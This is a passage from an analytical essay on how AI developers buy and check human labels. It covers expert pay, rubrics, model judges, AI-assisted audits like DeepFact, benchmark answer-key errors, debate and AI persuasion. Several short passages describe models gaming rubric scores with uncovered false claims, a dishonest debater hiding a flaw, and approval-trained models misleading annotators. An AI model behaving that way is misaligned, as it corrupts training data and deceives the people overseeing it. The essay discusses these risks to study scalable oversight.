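
The table shows how many labels $10,000 buys at $20 an hour for a general annotator and $180 an hour for a doctor, both near the middle of those ranges. The five-hour figure for how long one thorough judgement could take comes from *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by the research organisation Ought.

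| Time per label | General annotator | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | 10,000 | 1,111 |
| Half an hour | 1,000 | 111 |
| Five hours | 100 | 11 |

A doctor's half-hour check costs ninety times as much as a general annotator's three-minute look, because the doctor earns nine times as much per hour and spends ten times as long. The developer would have to pay for the extra time whoever did the work, so saving annotators' time matters as much as finding cheaper experts. Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 for each careful judgement, with the web pages collected in advance. At that price, $10,000 buys 4,000 judgements.

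These figures leave out the vendor's share. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and by June its gross revenue had reached $2 billion a year. Its customers therefore seem to pay a little over a third more than the contractors receive.

Specialists are not scarce in absolute terms. The $4 million a day goes to 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At $111 an hour, that pays for about 36,000 hours, or 72,000 half-hour checks, from a single company. Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that demand is still three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in making experts sound scarce. The number of people with epistemic skill is harder to estimate, because these rates mostly reflect professions and degrees.

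Developers have been moving their spending toward specialists. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off at least 500 people who had been training its chatbot, ahead of a tenfold increase in specialists, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The Decoder reported that staff had to take skills tests just before the cuts. Miller's *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026) says the company had stopped hiring specialists by the following June, but other reporting has not confirmed this. On Prolific, a British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants.

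These decisions show what developers are willing to buy, but not whether a small amount of expert judgement is enough. Some expert labels may not come from experts. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor has caught contractors using AI to critique the AI's output, and makes them install software that tracks their work.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

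If quick judgements contain information about slow ones, a developer could buy many quick judgements and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the slow judgements she didn't buy. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this with two tasks in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*.

In one task, people judged how likely it was that statements by American politicians and journalists were true, such as a claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since Congress passed an economic stimulus. They could search the web, and had 30 seconds to give a first probability, another 90 seconds to revise it, and then up to 360 seconds more. The correct answers came from PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking site. In the other task, people made rough estimates without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, in stages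 of 15, 60 and 180 seconds.

The researchers piloted the tasks with paid crowdworkers, but struggled to design a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to everything and looking up the estimates. They switched to volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgements. For the political task, 594 people made 7,974 judgements of 1,769 statements, counting each person's quick and slow answers separately. For the estimation task, 619 people made 18,577 judgements.

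Evans and colleagues then hid some of the slow answers and tested how well various methods predicted them. In the most demanding version, the methods could learn from the quick answers but only about 3% of the slow answers in the training data. The table gives the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Estimation |
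|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best method, learning from 3% of slow answers | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Best method, learning from all of them | 0.123 | 0.098 |

Learning from 3% of the slow answers gave about two thirds of the improvement gained by learning from all of them. But on the political statements, even the best method reduced the error by only 10% compared with predicting 50% every time.

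One reason is that the slow answers were only a little better than the quick ones. The researchers also tried predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence. The error of that prediction equals the squared error of the slow answers, and on the political statements it was 0.242. Answering 50% to everything would give 0.25. A model that predicted the slow answers perfectly would therefore have been a poor fact-checker. Eight minutes was apparently too short for most volunteers to settle most of the claims.

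The researchers also couldn't tell skilled volunteers from lucky ones. They ranked people on a random half of their estimation answers and compared them on the other half. The best two thirds might all have been equally accurate. The median volunteer answered only five questions, but it takes about 150 to tell whether someone is 80% accurate rather than 70%, by the calculation used for hidden test items.

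The method that did best on the political statements did not use their text. It predicted a person's slow answer from other answers to the same statement, so it doesn't help with a new claim that nobody has judged. With so few statements to train on, the language models of the time could not learn to recognise which ones were hard.

A better version would need tasks on which answers keep improving with more work, and enough time for people to do that work. Evans and colleagues also recommend practice questions, clearer wording, many more judgements per person, and richer answers than a single probability, such as a rating on a scale or a written review. They also suggest recording people's searches and reasoning. Having 100 people each make 150 half-hour judgements would cost $150,000 at $20 an hour and about $830,000 at $111. The researchers also wanted millions of questions, mostly with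 quick answers, so that a model could learn from the text. That requirement is probably out of date because current language models can already read a political claim and look for evidence, although this doesn't make the volunteers' slow answers any more accurate.

Chatbots sometimes collect quick labels for free by showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to find the users who answer carefully, in which one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful users choose the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who chooses it half the time is probably clicking at random. Telling these two users apart would take about 47 choices from each. But like other attention checks, this doesn't detect careful users who are mistaken.

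### A thousand good examples

Experts can also write good answers for a model to imitate through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues took a language model that had learned only to continue text and fine-tuned it on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without preference labels or a reward model. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

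Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in its first, much longer stage of training, and that the examples mainly teach it what form an answer should take. On this account, a thousand careful fact-checks might teach a model to look for a footnote on counting rules, but not how a particular city's police count offences, which it would have to look up.

A thousand answers that take two hours each would cost $222,000 at $111 an hour, less than half the price of the smaller data contracts that Lambert describes. If LIMA's conclusion held generally, the premise about price would be easy to satisfy.

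Later work has narrowed the claim that a small set of well-chosen examples is enough. Zhou and colleagues judged their model by people's preferences, which can reward confident style over accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) instead measured performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, and found that it kept improving as examples were added. Models learned the format of an answer quickly but needed more examples to get better at reasoning. *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) then took a newer model that had already trained on a great deal of mathematics and fine-tuned it on about 800 worked solutions. Afterwards, the model solved more than half the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition.

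These results are consistent if the number of examples needed depends on how much of the skill the model already has. Teaching it new facts through such training can even do harm. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that a model learned unfamiliar facts slowly and made up more answers to other questions as it learned them. A developer should therefore test the model on the task first. If it sometimes detects that a study lacked random assignment, a few hundred expert examples may make it do so reliably, but they will probably not be enough if it never does.

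Anecdotal evidence also suggests that models can learn quickly from one person. In Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, an Arabic article on specialist annotators, a speech and language consultant who worked through Mercor said that within a few weeks the model had learned so much from her corrections that it depended on her less. She didn't report a test of the model on cases that nobody had corrected.

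### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

A preference label compares two answers, but a rubric can be used to score every answer a model gives to the same question. Developers buy rubrics because most professional work has no automatic check. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI systems to do their old jobs, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for such work. On one Mercor project, several hundred people spent hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

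The best-known public example is *HealthBench*, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria from 262 doctors. Each criterion adds points to an answer's score or, if it describes a fault, subtracts them. A language model checks which criteria the answer meets, and the final score is the total divided by the highest possible total.

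For the question about green mucus, a doctor might write the following rubric (the points are invented).

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics do nothing against a virus | 8 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that call for a doctor | 5 | No | Yes |
| Has a warm tone | 2 | Yes | No |
| Claims that green mucus means a bacterial infection | −9 | Yes | No |
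| **Score** | | **0%** | **87%** |

Answer A's total is −7, which counts as zero, and Answer B gets 13 of 15 points. Three of the four annotators preferred Answer A, so the rubric reverses the majority's verdict. It also makes the value judgement visible, so anyone who thinks warmth should be worth more than two points can see the number and object to it.

The doctor supplies the medical knowledge and decides how much each point matters. The model only has to check whether an answer contains a given statement, which is much easier than deciding whether the statement is true. OpenAI found that its model and doctors agreed on whether answers met the criteria about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

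Developers can use these scores for training as well as testing. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on rubric scores, and it did better on medical questions than one trained on a language model's overall ratings. A language model wrote the rubrics, and they worked better when it had a good reference answer. An expert could therefore save much of her time by writing only the answer and leaving the list of criteria to the model, although she should check the list for mistakes.

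A rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. A model trained on rubric scores can learn to meet every criterion while adding a false claim that none of them covers. Expert-written rubrics are also expensive when each question needs its own. If an expert paid $111 an hour takes three hours to write one, $10,000 buys thirty. A developer can use these to score thousands of answers, but only answers to those thirty questions.

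General rubrics don't have to be written anew for each paper. "Did the researchers assign participants at random?" is a sensible criterion for almost any study of a treatment. But general questions can be hard to apply. Experienced reviewers who used a general tool to rate the risk of bias in trials barely agreed with each other until they had written instructions for the particular treatment and disease. A rubric for each subject, such as studies of meditation, may be a reasonable compromise, since experts could write it once and use it for hundreds of papers.

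### Model judges checked against people

A developer who uses a model for scoring has to find out how far to trust its scores. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, built a model judge for search results and compared it with human grades. The researchers work at Cohere, and the fourteen ranking systems they evaluated included Cohere's own.

The method addresses a weakness of comparisons. When a language model compares the results of one search, the Bradley-Terry scores only have meaning relative to other results for that search. The best result for one search may be excellent and the best result for another poor, but both can have a score of 2.

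To put all the searches on one scale, the model judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about each result, from whether the topic is right to whether the treatment is thorough. A result with calibrated score θ meets a criterion with probability

1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

where β is how difficult the criterion is to meet, and γ is how sharply it separates good results from bad ones. The method finds the shift and stretch for each search that make the comparison scores fit the yes-or-no answers. For the criterion that a page directly answers the question, β was 0.71 and γ was 1.16. If the first search needs no adjustment, its best result keeps a score of 2 and has an 82% chance of meeting this criterion. If the second search's scores have to come down by 3, its best result drops to −1 and has a 12% chance.

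Schmidt and colleagues had 46 paid annotators, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, grade 2,268 results without seeing the model's scores, and analysed 7,080 grades. The correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade was 0.54 before calibration and 0.80 after it. The calibrated scores also matched the annotators' average grades about as well as a second panel of annotators did (0.79 against 0.77). The annotators only checked the result and supplied none of the labels that set the scale, so a few thousand human grades were enough to test a judge that can score any number of documents.

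The judge measures relevance, though, and none of its five criteria covers accuracy. A page that clearly explained why green mucus needs antibiotics would meet most of them, even though the claim is false. The annotators answered similar questions about topic, usefulness and completeness, so their grades might not have revealed the problem. To build a comparable judge of accuracy, a developer would need criteria about evidence and annotators who could tell when the evidence was misleading.

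A small set of expert labels can also correct a model judge's average. Suppose the judge has scored a very large number of chatbot answers for accuracy, and doctors have scored a random 100 of them. The developer uses those 100 to fit a line that predicts the doctors' scores from the judge's, then applies it to all the answers. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, her estimate of the average accuracy is about as precise as if doctors had scored

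100 / (1 − ρ²)

answers. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 280 answers, and with 0.9 it is about 530. With 0.3, it is only 110, so a poor judge adds almost nothing.

This works even if the judge shares a popular false belief, as long as the doctors do not. But it corrects only the average score, and training uses the individual scores. The judge may still give a high score to each answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold. A hundred expert labels can therefore be enough to measure a chatbot's accuracy but far too few to make the judge safe to train on.

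### When the labels are worse than the model

A capable model may also be able to learn the intended task from imperfect labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a strong language model on labels from a much weaker one, mistakes included. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

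A GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered much of the gap on standard language tasks, especially when the training let it keep answers it was confident about. It usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. These models are now old, but the results illustrate that the method depends on the strong model already being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so that the labels only have to indicate which task it should do.

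Shared errors are again the main danger. If most annotators wrongly believe that green mucus means bacteria, a strong model may learn to report what most people believe instead of what is true, because popular belief fits their labels better. A developer could train on 10,000 ordinary labels, then use 100 expert labels on questions the public usually gets wrong to check which the model has learned.

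Experts may not need to label the hardest cases for training. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. If this carries over to judging research, specialists could label studies whose flaws are clear to them, which takes less time and produces fewer mistakes. A developer would still need some difficult studies to test whether the training had worked.

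### Using outcomes in place of experts

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden advises people who want AI systems to have better judgement to use computation instead of human knowledge. He bases this on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which build in expert knowledge tend to lose to general methods once computers become powerful enough. On this view, a rubric that took a doctor three hours to write gives only a temporary advantage.

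His main example is forecasting questions that AI systems write and later resolve from the news. When he wrote the essay in 2024, he worried that models might not yet be good enough to make this easy. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger had two fairly small models produce pairs of forecasts for events, ranked each pair by which forecast was closer to the outcome, and trained the models on the rankings. Accuracy rose by 7% to 10% without any annotator judging the forecasts.

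Where outcomes are plentiful, they can easily be better value than expert estimates. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time. A single outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, estimates this with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If an expert's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, their variance is 0.01, so one of them is about as accurate as the average of 21 outcomes. But 21 automatically resolved questions may cost less than a minute of her time. Collecting more outcomes also avoids any error that she and her colleagues share.

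Past events could provide even more practice. In *Project ideas*, an earlier list of proposals, Finnveden suggests sorting a model's training data by date, so that it can forecast events it has not yet read about and get a score on each. The difficulty is keeping out information from the future, because a publisher may have updated an old news article after the event it discusses. One research team avoided this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, but that cut its system off from most of the web. Finnveden points out that some dating mistakes, such as giving an old article too recent a date, do little harm because they only leave the model a bit less to read.

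No later event will show whether the claim that "violent crime has doubled" was misleading. A fact-checker may publish a verdict, but that is another slow judgement that somebody has to pay for. Replications do provide outcomes for studies, but they are slow and few, and a replication can repeat the original study's flaw.

A developer can create some answers by planting flaws in descriptions of sound studies, as she might to test annotators. A language model could make thousands of such changes. Skilled people would still have to confirm that the original studies were sound and that the changes mattered. The model being trained would practise only on the kinds of flaw someone had thought to plant.

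People would have to judge long-range forecasts, so Finnveden wants the lessons from shorter forecasts to be understandable to them. A model that predicts tomorrow's news may rely on habits that nobody can put into words, so nobody could judge whether those habits still make sense for the next decade. Many questions in philosophy will never have known answers. Finnveden hopes that ways of reasoning that succeed on questions with known answers will also work on these, but nobody can check this against outcomes.

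## Where skilled annotators fail and what AI assistance changes

Developers still need skilled annotators for questions that later events won't settle, but even specialists got more than a quarter of GPQA's science questions wrong. AI systems now write research reports that draw on many technical papers, and these reports are even harder to check.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

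*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check long AI-written reports. It recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, because professors in a pilot had often been less alert to fine details. Each student wrote six research questions on subjects she had published on, and AI systems wrote a report to answer each one. She picked the three she felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 claims from each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The researchers favoured claims that were central to a report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and students had to pass a hidden test to get all of it.

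The test consisted of known-answer items, which made up about a quarter of the claims. The researchers aimed for four items with planted errors for every genuine one. They planted the errors by altering sentences from the reports. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance, they credited each of two papers with the other's finding. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of several factors linked to language learners' listening scores to the main one.

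Working alone, the students labelled 87 of these 143 items correctly (60.8%). This figure depends heavily on the mix of items. Because 120 of the 143 had planted errors, marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, despite being useless for fact-checking. If the students accepted all 23 genuine claims, they caught 64 of the planted errors (53%) and would have scored about 77% on a test with equal numbers of genuine claims and planted errors. Even if they rejected every genuine claim, they missed 33 planted errors.

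Huang and colleagues' pilot suggests that it is hard to have several specialists check each claim. Annotators took longer and made more errors when a report was slightly outside their specialty, such as when a researcher who studies how to train language models by reward checked a report on making them look things up, or the reverse. Second annotators from a slightly different specialty also tended to defer to the first annotator, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

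### Auditing labels with AI challengers

Huang and colleagues then had AI agents challenge the students' labels, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. The specialist labels every claim alone. These labels form the first version of the dataset.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. The specialist compares the agent's case with the reasons for the existing label, and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
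4. The changed labels go into a new version of the dataset, and the researchers score the agent against that version.
5. A stronger agent challenges the new version, and the process repeats.

If an annotator labelled the claim that violent crime has doubled as "supported", an agent that found the footnote on counting rules would challenge the label. The annotator would then only have to open the footnote and decide whether it matters.

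The researchers warned the students that both the agents and the students' own earlier labels could be wrong, and did not tell them how good each agent was. There were four rounds, including the unaided one.

| Round | Agent that challenged the labels | Claims that needed expert work | Accuracy on the hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | A general research agent (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 80.4% |
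| 2 | The researchers' own fact-checking agent (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | The same agent with a newer model (GPT-5) | 182 | 90.9% |

The three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time.

Huang and colleagues also report how often students changed their minds. The next table converts their percentages into numbers of hidden items. The totals match the first audit round.

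| Student's first label | Agent's verdict | Label after the audit | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The students accepted 32 of 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of 23 mistaken ones. The agent alone was right on 104 items, or 73%, so the students and the agent together did better than either alone. But the agent challenges a label only when it disagrees, so the 16 errors that the students and the agent shared stayed in the dataset.

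### Other explanations for the improvement

Accuracy rose by 30 points, but the experiment had no comparison group that only rechecked the same claims. Some of the improvement may have come from a second, third and fourth chance to think. Most of the test items were planted errors, so anything that made the students more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

The later gains may be due mostly to the agents. Accuracy rose each time a stronger agent took over, and when Huang and colleagues replaced the students with AI auditors, the audited labels were again more accurate than the challenging agent's verdicts. The first audit is the clearest evidence that people contributed, because the students' decisions raised accuracy from the agent's 73% to 80%.

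The result also rests on apparently only five students, since there were fifteen reports and each student checked three. The researchers tested whether the improvements could be due to chance by resampling the reports as though they were independent, but reports checked by the same student are not independent. One unusually careless or careful student could have moved the figures by several points.

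Another possible explanation for the low starting score is that the students lacked time more than skill. The whole project, including a second set of reports that the researchers' own team checked, took just over 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. In the pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours. When the researchers later revealed the hidden items and explained how they had made them, the students agreed with the intended answer for 99.3% of the items, so they could recognise the errors once someone pointed them out.

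No ordinary annotators labelled the same claims, so the experiment doesn't refute the premise that some people err much less than others. Judging by GPQA, ordinary annotators would probably have done worse than the specialists. But at 25 minutes a claim, one specialist's unaided label is too unreliable to serve as the correct answer, and in a narrow field there may be nobody else to ask.

Labels audited with an AI agent's help can favour that agent when developers use them to compare AI systems. On the finished dataset, Huang and colleagues' agent, which had proposed many of the corrections, scored 83.4%, while its best rival scored 69.1%. The researchers acknowledge that repeated audits can adapt a dataset to the tendencies of the agents involved. They plan to have experts recheck the dataset whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed.

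### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Specialists' mistakes also get into the answer keys of published tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists around the world wrote to test AI systems. FutureHouse, a research organisation, used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published literature, and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

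Besides haste, the way the exam's questions were selected probably contributed to the errors. The exam's creators kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, but a correct answer is marked as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, the filter keeps 95 hard questions along with the 50 that have wrong answers. About a third of the resulting test then has wrong answers, although the specialists made mistakes on only 5% of their questions. This share grows as models improve.

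Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, using outside specialists, repeated attempts by several AI models, and a final decision by their own experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions, nearly three quarters of the exam, can't all be counted as having wrong answers, because some repairs dealt with ambiguous wording or missing assumptions, and the team lacked the expertise to settle some of the uncertain questions. After the repairs, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

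Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models that the exam tests. Their checks also used AI answers as evidence, so some repairs could have changed the answer key to match a mistake that several models share. Specialists made the final decisions, which should limit this risk.

An expert can catch some of her own mistakes by writing out her reasoning. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required the mathematicians who contributed questions to submit a full solution with each one, although nobody used the solutions to score the models. In several cases, writing the solution revealed an error and led to a corrected answer. Many contributors also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. After the workshop, the contributors rechecked all of their questions that no model had solved, because the filter would leave most of the wrong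 answers among them.

Older datasets of expert labels may contain even more errors. Huang and colleagues ran their agent on 200 sentences from *ExpertQA*, a 2024 dataset in which specialists rated chatbot answers. All 200 were labelled "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect", and the agent disagreed with 90 of the labels. The researchers set 14 of these aside as impossible to check and gave 30 of the others to specialists. These specialists saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict, and they agreed with the agent on 28. If the remaining disputes are similar, about 71 of the 200 labels were wrong. The specialists could use AI tools themselves, though, and may have repeated some of the agent's mistakes. The sample also contained equal numbers of the two labels, so its error rate may not apply to the whole dataset.

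Errors in a test's answer key matter when developers use the test to select annotators. If 29% of the key is wrong, an annotator who answers every question correctly will score about 71%, and a developer with a pass mark of 80% will reject her.

### Judging between two sides

An audit is easier than a fresh check because the annotator only has to recognise good evidence that someone else has found. In the debate method that Irving and Askell discussed, two opponents also look for weaknesses in each other's case. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, one of them false, and each takes three minutes to check. A judge working alone may need an hour to find the false step, but only three minutes to check it if an opponent points it out.

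This advantage depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw and explain it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it must be wrong somewhere but can't say where, which leaves the judge with no single step to check.

Early experiments with human judges were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read in full. Two people who had the whole story argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

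Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the right answer, presumably because the true side is easier to argue well when an opponent can expose false statements. The models in that experiment are old. In both experiments, unlike in real disputes, the story contained all the relevant evidence and judges could trust that the quotations were genuine.

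In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues moved closer to real disputes by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with a debate between two AI advisers than with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges who started with mainstream views on the pandemic and about 5 for sceptics.

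None of these experiments was designed to compare skilled judges with ordinary ones, so they don't settle whether debate requires superjudges. Khan and colleagues also used AI judges, which were weaker than the human ones. The AI judges' accuracy rose 28 points, from 48% without help to 76% after debates, and the human judges' accuracy rose by the same amount. If a judge needs some minimum ability for debate to help, both groups seem to have had it for questions about stories. Rahman and colleagues' result suggests that a judge's existing beliefs matter on contested subjects.

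### Assistance that persuades

An annotator who consults a single AI assistant has no opponent to point out its mistakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The experts' role was to persuade these people, who were ordinary survey participants.

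AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write messages as short as a person's, at a person's speed.

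Without that limit, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look them all up. The kinds of persuader that made more claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

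Annotators are in a somewhat better position than Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who had no instructions to check anything and no reward for being right. The students in the DeepFact experiment had both, and they rejected 19 of 23 mistaken challenges. But the agents making those challenges were trying to be accurate. If an agent had challenged every correct label with a false one, and the students had resisted at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen from 61% to about 50%. A model that had learned to win annotators' approval, like those Wen and colleagues trained, might mislead them more often than an honest agent does by accident.

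Knowing the subject seems to offer limited protection against AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The better-informed people were not specialists, so an expert on police statistics might resist much better, but no experiment has yet tested this.

The AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The fading doesn't help a developer, because annotators record their labels straight after reading the AI's argument, and those labels stay in the dataset even after the annotators change their minds back.

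A developer can make assistance more informative by limiting its length, requiring a source for each claim, and having a second system argue the other side. Finnveden also suggests training AI systems to flag arguments that would be persuasive whether or not their conclusions were true. The developer can test whether an assistant informs or merely persuades by having it argue for the wrong answer on some items whose answers are known. A useful assistant leads annotators to correct more labels when it is right than they spoil when it is wrong. In the first DeepFact audit, they corrected 32 labels and spoiled 4.

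### When a model forecasts better than its judges

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with hundreds of entrants and questions on subjects such as oil prices and disease outbreaks. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

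In February, Metaculus (2026) had reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The cup doesn't show that AI has already overtaken the professionals, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Its questions also resolve within about four months.

The evidence that AI systems now match superforecasters is disputed. ForecastBench tests both on the same kinds of question. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline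 stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair, and the institute plans to collect new predictions from them this autumn.

Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the price will get similar scores even if one has much better judgement, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of equal skill.

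About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there thought the systems had improved since but were probably still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasts several years ahead remain largely untested, because competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough.

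Even with these doubts, developers have little reason to buy human forecasts to train models on short-range questions. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes ten minutes. People are still needed when there will be no outcome to check or when someone has to gather facts that are not online, for instance by phoning the police to ask how they count offences.

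Human labels can also help developers find a model's mistakes, even if the model is usually right. Suppose a model judges whether 1,000 claims are misleading and gets 90% right, an annotator gets 75% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 300 claims. The model will be right on 225 of these, so always siding with the annotator would make the labels worse. But the model will be wrong on the other 75, so thoroughly investigating the 300 disputed claims would catch three quarters of its 100 errors, and the developer wouldn't have to investigate the remaining 700 claims.

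The remaining 25 errors are claims that both the model and the annotator get wrong. That number rises if they share a mistaken belief, or if the annotator asks the model before she answers. If she accepts its verdict half the time, she will disagree with it on only 150 claims on average, and the investigation will find about 37 of the model's errors instead of 75. Annotators checking a model should therefore record their first answer without its help, as the students did in the DeepFact experiment.
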